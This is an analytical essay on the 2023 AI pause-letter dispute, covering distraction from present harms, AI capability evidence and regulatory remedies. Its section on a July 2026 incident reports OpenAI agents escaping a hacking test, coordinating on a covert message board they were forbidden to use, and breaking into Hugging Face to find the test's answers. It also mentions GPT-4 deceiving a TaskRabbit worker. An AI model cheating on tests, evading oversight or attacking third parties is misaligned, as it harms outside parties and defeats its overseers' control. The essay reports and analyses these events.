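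In July of that year, OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). A company is unlikely to take these steps just for publicity.

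In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and other work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

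OpenAI makes money by selling access to its models, so these decisions were probably expensive. Supporters of the pause letter can argue that a company that saw danger only as a selling point would have kept training and released the model on time, and that OpenAI's researchers evidently took at least some of the risks seriously.

Critics can reply that OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to stop. Its agents had apparently broken into another company's systems, and it had to consider lawsuits, regulators and its customers' trust. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes for similar reasons, so stopping doesn't show that OpenAI feared for humanity. The first pause was also short, and reporting that a model is too hard to control to release may still impress investors.

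The comparison with a recall is good because it explains the pauses without assuming that anyone at OpenAI feared extinction. The point about investors is weaker, because if releasing a model and withholding it both count as advertising, no decision by the company could count against the charge. The pauses make it hard to argue that AI companies' warnings are *only* a sales technique, though the warnings may still help sales. The pauses are not evidence about why anyone wrote or signed the 2023 letter.

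## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction claim is that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, criticised the pause letter for focusing on hypothetical risks, saying "it distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She thought the letter overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft in the American AI market, the threat to creative workers' jobs, and companies' exaggerated claims about their products.

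Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms only if those harms would have received more attention without it. Present harms may get too little attention today, but that may have been true before 2023 as well.

The warnings could affect what individuals worry about, what newspapers print, what funders pay for, or what legislators and regulators do. Myers West was talking about regulation. Evidence about one of these effects does not settle the others, because voters can worry about two problems at once while a parliamentary committee has time for a hearing on only one.

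Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads technology executives to dominate the policy debate, companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues found both premises largely unsupported but accepted that there could be some trade-offs. Uuk works at FLI, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

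Their best objection is that the success of ChatGPT could explain both the spread of warnings about catastrophe and the simultaneous growth of investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT also made people more interested in present harms, so much of the evidence against the distraction claim has the same problem.

### What individuals worry about

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by showing warnings to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

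Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of introductory text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

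The warnings made readers rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If the distraction claim were right about individuals, these readers should also have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

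| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

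Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the one from February is statistically clear. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold and is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. The June study, which had more participants, did not reproduce the fall. Each of its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas each participant in May rated one chosen at random. The June estimates and their unadjusted P values make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of the three ten-point scales. Reading about extinction once therefore does little, if anything, to reduce people's concern about biased software or lost jobs.

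In June, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of both about equally. This pattern held even among those who had just read about extinction.

A year of alarming news might still draw concern away from present harms, even though five headlines did not. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more warnings. The rating scales also did not force participants to choose between dangers, since they could give every danger a nine. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes by impact, which is closer to a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

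Hoes described the result more cautiously than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Nobody appears to have published a replication or a formal reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

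Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction claim in 2023, praised the article and wrote that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared, so its experiments were not the reason. He distinguished individual opinion from the work of groups that lobby for policy, and thought events had not supported the claim about either.

### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

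Public concern about AI matters less to politicians if nobody acts on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

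Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

If warnings of extinction move so few people, they take little public energy away from campaigns for workers or children. But then it is also harder to argue that the warnings created a public demand for regulation that benefited everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the later statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

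The method measures only how messages compare with one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, summarised in *Paper Summary*, found that media items raised awareness of extinction risk. The two results are compatible, because people can become aware of a danger without acting on it.

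The organisations behind the message test are AI risk campaigners that want policies to reduce the chance of extinction. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to come last, which makes the result more believable. They concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If this works, concern about present harms would help the people who fear extinction, the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts.

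### Searches and followers after spring 2023

Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on an analysis from late 2023, which compared Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, new policies and other indicators before and after interest in existential risk surged that spring. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety community than to the ethics community.

Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) from the months just before the surge to the months after it. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 and for the AI Now Institute by 0.9. Searches for Gebru (+0.1) and Bender (−0.1) hardly changed, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or soon after the surge.

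These figures show that interest in present harms did not collapse, but the warnings could still have distracted people from those harms. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing attention to everything connected with AI, and there is no comparison case, such as a country that received ChatGPT but not the warnings. If searches for "algorithmic bias" would have increased by 1.5 standard deviations without the warnings, an increase of 0.5 would mean that the warnings prevented most of the increase.

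To try to deal with this, the analysis estimated the effect of interest in existential risk after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Search interest in Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. Search interest in "copyright" fell by 0.3, which would fit the complaint that artists were losing out, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. All these estimates assume that nothing else affected both series at once, which is unlikely in a spring when new models and controversies appeared every few weeks.

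Searches for a critic's name are also a poor measure of attention to the issues she cares about. Many people probably looked up Bender because reporters had asked her to respond to predictions of doom. They may have learned that she thought the predictions were hype without learning anything about the workers who filter violent text.

### What newspapers print

Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk took up a small part of the news about AI harms, less than discrimination and bias did. Their figures do not show what newspapers would have printed otherwise, but they make it unlikely that existential risk displaced most coverage of anything else.

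Opinion pages might be more vulnerable, since editors choose only a few pieces a day and like a dramatic argument. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that focused on it. Three researchers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks.

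Sweden is a good place to look for warnings of extinction taking over opinion pages, because Tegmark, FLI's president, is Swedish and appears in the national media as an expert. But the study covered only 74 articles over more than two decades and ended seven months after the pause letter. The researchers also divided the articles among themselves, so differences in judgement could have affected the trend.

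According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, coverage of AI increased so much after November 2022 that almost any AI subject probably received more space than before. Existential risk could therefore take a larger share of coverage without reducing the number of articles on other subjects, though it could still displace them from the front page, where space did not grow.

### What funders pay for

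*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper sceptical of one of the main arguments for AI catastrophe, reports that FLI received over $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. This is the largest sum that critics could point to, but it is almost certainly the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot have caused the gift, though it did pay for some of them.

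In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for technical work on controlling AI systems. Later that year the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI were still "profoundly underfunded". It was appealing to other donors, so it had reason to stress the shortage.

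Money for work on present harms also increased. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, five months after the pause letter, raising the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In October 2025 ten foundations launched a fund called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years (Griffin, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*). One of its first grants was $500,000 for Myers West's institute, to work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

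None of this shows what the foundations would have given if nobody had talked about extinction, and they may take years to change their priorities. But a grant can displace another cause only if the donor would otherwise have supported it. Buterin and Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety because they feared catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for counselling for content moderators. Displacement is more plausible where one budget covers both fields, as in a government research council or a university department with one post to fill. Figures from private foundations are of very little use in judging those budgets.

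### What legislators do

The clearest case of existential risk taking up much of an official agenda is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said in advance that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the summit with climate summits, which focus on warming and leave air pollution to other meetings.

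The comparison works only if the other meetings happen and have as much influence. A summit takes up the time of ministers and senior officials, and everyone else infers from it which problems a government considers important. The critics were right that present harms received less attention here, though the alternative to a summit on existential risk may have been no summit rather than one on labour conditions.

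A House of Lords committee shared the critics' worry. It said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, objects that both sides of this argument neglect poorer countries. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns had done damage before large language models existed.

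Most American evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe has not crowded out present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although he issued it only months after interest in existential risk surged that spring. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and transparency. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and few bills become law.

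In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks from the biggest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could be just as dangerous. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content that year, so bills on present harms became law while the best-known bill on catastrophic risk failed. SB 1047 must still have taken up time that legislators and lobbyists could have spent on other things, but nobody has measured how much.

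### Whether worries about AI compete

Many supporters of the pause think worries about AI reinforce one another. Someone who hears that a chatbot might one day escape control may also start to ask who checks chatbots now. Swoboda and colleagues argue that existential risk strengthens the case for regulating current systems because it adds to what could go wrong. Narayanan came to a similar view after watching American policy. He thought the safety and ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were reluctant to work together.

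The critics' best answer is that even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, agendas and budgets are limited. A regulator with twenty inspectors must decide what they will inspect. A bill's sponsor can persuade colleagues to accept only so many requirements, and will drop some to save the rest. In Swoboda and colleagues' example of such a choice, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think that effort ineffective.

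Both arguments can be right at different stages. While AI is rising up the political agenda, any alarming story about it may help everyone who wants regulation. Once legislators start writing a particular law or budget, each provision competes with the others. Myers West's complaint about regulation and enforcement mostly concerns this later stage, while the surveys and search figures mostly concern the earlier one. The critics could therefore still be right about the later stage, which matters most to them, but they have offered little evidence beyond the British summit.

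An experiment could test whether talk of catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms. Before a session opened, researchers could randomly assign several hundred American state legislators to receive regular briefings on existential risk, on present harms, on both, or on neither. They would then record what each office did about present harms during the session, including the bills it sponsored, the amendments it traded away, the witnesses it invited and the hours its staff spent. If the distraction claim is right, offices briefed only on existential risk should do less about present harms than offices given no briefing. If worries about AI reinforce one another, they should do at least as much. The offices briefed on both would matter most, because their choices would show which provisions legislators keep when they cannot keep everything.

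## Whether the feared systems were imaginary

In the DAIR statement, the four authors dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as "imagined" and "imaginary", and wrote of "the companies claiming to build them". They could have meant that the AI systems of 2023 did not compete with people at general tasks, that companies were not on the way to building systems that would, or that software is never a mind, however well it performs. They did not separate these claims, but each needs its own evidence, because a program might outperform every lawyer and programmer alive and still not have a mind.

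### GPT-4 and the phrase "human-competitive"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in the letter that AI systems were "becoming" human-competitive at general tasks. In its FAQ, FLI went further and called them "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". It did not specify which people it was comparing them with, or how reliably a system had to perform to count as human-competitive.

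OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contains evidence for both sides. GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, which is based on the test American lawyers must pass. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, it scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles. Its rating on Codeforces, a site where programmers compete, was in the bottom 5%. OpenAI wrote that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

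In the *Sparks* preprint, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They worried that the model had seen published tests during training, so they made up many problems of their own. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. They also found that it planned badly, and admitted that their method was informal. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the version Microsoft had used.

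Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes developers for crediting a model with a general capability, such as reasoning, after testing it on a limited set of questions. She argues that they have no basis for this without a theory of how the system gets its answers right more often than chance. The model may only be producing likely sequences of words, which the testers interpret as reasoning.

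Her objection is most persuasive for exams designed for humans. A bar examiner can ask a few hundred questions and infer that a candidate who passes can also do much that the exam did not test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. The inference works because people who can answer the questions usually have those other abilities too. A model trained on vast amounts of legal text might answer the same questions without them.

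But a company that wants a working program does not need the software that writes it to reason. Finding out whether GPT-4 was competitive in this practical sense required giving it whole pieces of work, which METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has since done. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's "50% time horizon" at 3.5 minutes, meaning that GPT-4 would succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person that long. At that level, it would not keep up with skilled employees.

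The ethics researchers were therefore largely right about the systems of 2023. GPT-4 could compete with people on exam questions and some other short tasks, but not at general work. FLI's "becoming" was defensible as a description of the trend, but FLI overstated the case by writing "already" in the FAQ.

FLI also had an answer for readers who still thought that AGI was hype. "Regardless how we name it", it wrote, AI systems were growing more powerful and nobody knew their upper limit. It gave three examples of danger:

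- In 2022 researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could be used to design new biochemical weapons instead.
- OpenAI reported that testers could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep bots off websites.
- A person died by suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot similar to GPT.

These examples support FLI's claim that AI can be dangerous whatever people call it, but not its claim that AI was human-competitive. The drug-design model had one narrow use, and the chatbot did not need to match human intelligence to harm a vulnerable person. Both fit the authors' view that the danger comes from what people and companies do with software. Only the TaskRabbit example resembles the loss of control that FLI feared, and in that case people had prompted the model.

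### What companies built in the next three years

METR's measure makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with later systems. METR has skilled people carry out tasks in areas such as programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

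where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is the length of the task for a person, not the time the model spends on it, which may be much shorter.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in the same METR table. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or about eight doublings in the three years between GPT-4's release and METR's test of Mythos.

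METR considers values of this measure above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks, so the figure for Mythos is a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a 270-fold increase.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while much office work depends on knowing colleagues, customers and unwritten rules. So the result does not mean that Mythos could replace a programmer for two working days, let alone a nurse or a manager.

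Bender's objection to tests also applies here, but less strongly. METR's tasks are samples of real technical work, so a model that completes them has done something useful, whatever explains its success. Concluding that the model can do other kinds of work would require the sort of inference she rejects.

In a September 2023 interview with TIME, Bender gave a reason to expect slower progress. She said that a machine-learning system can learn only what its training data contains, and that to hope for more was "expecting magic". The interview is quoted on the *News* page of the website for *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna. Developers have since trained models further by having them attempt problems and using a program to score the results. They have also connected models to search engines and other tools. Her remark may still be true if training data includes the results of those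 attempts, but then it limits what models can learn much less than a reader in 2023 would have assumed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, is a different kind of evidence because nobody designed it to measure ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out "end to end", with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

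OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. Marcus explained in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers through a previously unknown security flaw to look for the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined limited records at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board when they were not supposed to communicate, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during tests, apparently on a smaller scale.

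Some critics took the incident as evidence of OpenAI's carelessness more than of its models' power. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also attributes the incident to poor restrictions on the agents and says commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's account of its own products.

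If Khlaaf is right about the engineering, the escape from OpenAI's test environment is weak evidence of ability, because a badly built environment is easy to escape. But the agents also broke into another company through a flaw its defenders didn't know about, and OpenAI's carelessness did not make that easy. Higgins's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the order of events, since Hugging Face had described the attacker as an autonomous AI system five days before OpenAI said anything.

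Marcus, who has doubted language models for years, took a middle position. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the attack, and stressed that the system did not set its own high-level goals and was only trying to cheat on a test. He still thought the incident should be a "wake up call", because nobody could guarantee that later models would not do the same.

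The incident and METR's results are strong evidence that companies were on the way to building the systems FLI feared. The authors gave no date in their statement, so it can't be judged wrong as a forecast. But they used the word "imaginary" to argue that people should focus on other problems, which was good advice only if such systems were far off. Within three and a half years, companies had built software that could do hours of skilled technical work and that could attack a third party without anyone asking it to. Systems that could take control of civilisation remain hypothetical.

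### What the authors say now

Bender has not changed her mind. In the encyclopedia article, she writes that none of the technologies sold as AI match the claims companies make for them, or soon will. Her preprint is dated January 2026, before METR tested Mythos and before the intrusion.

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Companies use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend films and match photographs of faces. She writes that grouping these programs together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly, when engineers built each program for its own purpose.

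She is right that success at predicting proteins does not make face recognition more reliable, and that salespeople benefit from the confusion. But a single language model can translate, write code and answer questions about law, so putting different products under one name only partly explains why AI seems flexible.

In 2025 Bender debated Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, on whether chatbots understand language or only simulate it. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes the event. METR's results would not settle the question, since two people can agree on how many tasks a model completes and still disagree about whether it understands any of them.

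Mitchell's position is closer to FLI's than her signature on the 2023 statement might suggest. According to TIME's profile *Margaret Mitchell*, she thinks AI is less powerful than many people claim. But in 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published the paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell* quotes part of their definition of such agents, which begins with software "capable of creating context-specific plans".

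Mitchell and her colleagues rank systems by how much control people hand over to them. The lowest level covers programs whose output has no effect on what happens next. At higher levels, a model chooses which tools to use and, further up, whether to continue to another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people increase with each transfer of control, and that systems at the top level are too dangerous to build.

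Their argument does not depend on the software being conscious or more intelligent than people. An unreliable program with broad permissions may be more dangerous than a reliable one, because its mistakes take effect before anyone can check them. The intrusion more than a year later fits this concern well. Mitchell appears not to have commented on it publicly, even though her employer was the victim, so it is not known whether she thinks it confirms the paper.

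In March 2026 she also clarified the phrase "stochastic parrot", which made the 2021 paper famous. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that language models are intelligent. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on LessWrong, she distinguishes language models from "AI systems" and does not call the latter stochastic parrots. The distinction matters because a limit on what a language model learns from text need not limit what an agent can do, since an agent combines the model with other software, such as tools for searching the web and running code.

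The same essay disputes her claim that the phrase was meant as a warning against treating software as human, though it accepts that the 2021 paper contains such a warning. It argues that the parrot criticism is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the criticism clearly. This complaint is fair, because people have used the phrase for two different claims: that language models do not know what words refer to, and that they will never do a programmer's job.

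Gebru has written more about why people want to build AGI than about what current models can do. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and Émile P. Torres trace that goal to a family of ideologies, including longtermism, with roots in 20th-century eugenics. They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for and the conditions it must work in. Nobody can specify this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can adequately test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

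This makes AGI a badly defined project, but it could still be harmful. If companies are trying to build something that nobody can test, there is more reason to worry about what they produce. FLI reached a similar conclusion by assuming instead that the companies would succeed.

### Whether software has a mind of its own

The evidence about performance does not show that a program has a mind. Bender's article uses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, to illustrate why people think otherwise. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as swapping "you" and "I" and turning a statement into a question. Weizenbaum expected anyone who knew the rules to see that it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

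"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued in 2021 that readers see intention in any fluent text, so the fact that a chatbot seems to have a mind is poor evidence that it does. This does not prove that no software could have a mind, but FLI, which introduced the word "minds", gave no evidence that any could.

The danger FLI described does not depend on the word either. A commentator on the intrusion said that OpenAI's models had not gone "rogue" because they "didn't develop their own agenda". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepted that the models kept the objective OpenAI had given them, which was to score well on the test. He replied that in the classic thought experiments about dangerous AI, the machine also pursues the goal people gave it, but in a way they did not want. Similarly, a chess program works towards checkmate and can beat a person whether or not it desires checkmate.

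The researchers can therefore be right that the software has no mind, and FLI can also be right that its developers may be unable to control it. Casey Newton made a similar point in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour and that the most advanced models are "not fully under the control of their makers". He admitted that attributing intentions to models risks excusing the people who built them, but complained that sceptics argue about definitions to avoid the underlying problem.

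Sceptics have a practical reason to care about the wording, though. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions may end up building OpenAI's defence for it. By then, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Khlaaf also thinks talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape blame while making its models sound powerful.

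Bender's article uses work by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain how this happens. Many people contribute to a piece of software, so no one person seems responsible. Companies write licences that deny liability, and customers accept bugs as normal. People also blame the computer because it was the immediate cause of the harm.

The researchers' 2023 demand that builders answer for their products therefore still applies, even though AI has improved. OpenAI decided to test its agents' hacking ability, to switch off safeguards, and, in Newton's account, to leave the models "essentially" unattended for days. Investigators can ask who made each of those decisions without settling whether the agents had intentions.

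## A pause or regulation of companies

In spring 2023 the four ethics researchers asked for government to make AI companies answer for the systems they sell, rather than stop them from building new ones. FLI asked for some of both, but it put the limit on building first and in its headline. The table compares the remedies in the two texts.

| Remedy | Pause letter | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking systems, which would also track leaked models | It should "always be clear" when people encounter synthetic media |
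| Disclosure of training data and model design | None, though research should make systems more "transparent" | Companies must document and disclose both |
| Liability | For "AI-caused harm" | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| Audits | Outside experts audit safety protocols; auditing and certification more widely | None |
| Limits on training | A pause of at least six months above GPT-4, by government order if necessary | None |
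| Public funding | Technical safety research, and institutions to cope with disruption | None |
| Labour protection | None | Rules against exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders"; laboratories and independent experts write the protocols | Neither tech leaders nor academics who depend on their money; the people most affected should have a say |

Both sides wanted synthetic media marked and companies held liable, and neither trusted the heads of those companies. But if a company was selling a chatbot in April 2023 while training a more powerful successor, FLI's pause would have stopped the training but not the sales. The researchers' rules would have let the training continue, but required the company to publish what the chatbot was trained on and take responsibility for the damage it did.

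A legislature could pass both a pause and rules on disclosure and liability. If it has time for only one, the choice depends largely on when dangerous systems might arrive. Disclosure and liability rules are useful even if such systems never arrive, but a pause would be much less useful in that case. If the systems are close, rules that take effect after an injury may come too late.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against a pause

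Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton made the strongest case against a pause as a remedy in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The essay also makes the distraction claim, which Narayanan later gave up, but its objections to a pause do not depend on that claim.

They argued that a pause would do nothing about models already in use. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. Workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Hackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details, and an assistant with access to someone's email would give them more to steal. None of these problems required a model larger than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. They thought a "feel-good"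 pause would make such a policy harder to discuss.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that FLI had borrowed the idea of containment from nuclear weapons and human cloning, where it suits the technology better. Language models cost far less to build, the cost was falling, and many people knew how to build them. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, with abilities in the same class as GPT-3, took up four gigabytes and ran on a 2020 laptop. Once thousands of people have copied such a file, nobody can recall it. Kapoor and Narayanan added that progress no longer came mainly from making models bigger. Developers were connecting models to other software, so the two expected new risks to come from thousands of applications that a limit on training would not affect.

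They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool. They also feared that companies would use alarm about powerful models as an excuse to deny access to outside researchers who look for flaws.

Supporters of a pause had only a partial answer on models already in use. The Future of Life Institute argued in *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy paper of 12 April 2023, that the "frantic" pace of development would make misinformation and discrimination significantly worse. That is plausible for faked video, which improves with each generation of models. The argument does not cover content moderators paid two dollars an hour, whose wages do not depend on the size of the next model.

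They had a better answer on containment. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of stopping AGI development, points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI requires enormous computations. Because these are so difficult and expensive, "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". FLI had made a similar argument in its policy paper. Training GPT-4 had taken thousands of specialised chips running for months and, by one estimate, about eight times the computing power of the next largest model. Only a few companies make or own such chips in large numbers, so a government can find the chips more easily than data or talent.

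Kapoor and Narayanan were right that nobody could contain LLaMA, but FLI wanted to prevent models that did not exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that costs were falling, which still limits what FLI's remedy could achieve. Suppose a government bans training runs above some amount of computing power, and a dangerous model would need eight times that amount. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, someone can train the model within the limit after three years. In general, the ban delays a model that needs k times the permitted computing power by log₂(k) halving periods. The government could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but it would then have to restrict more and more developers.

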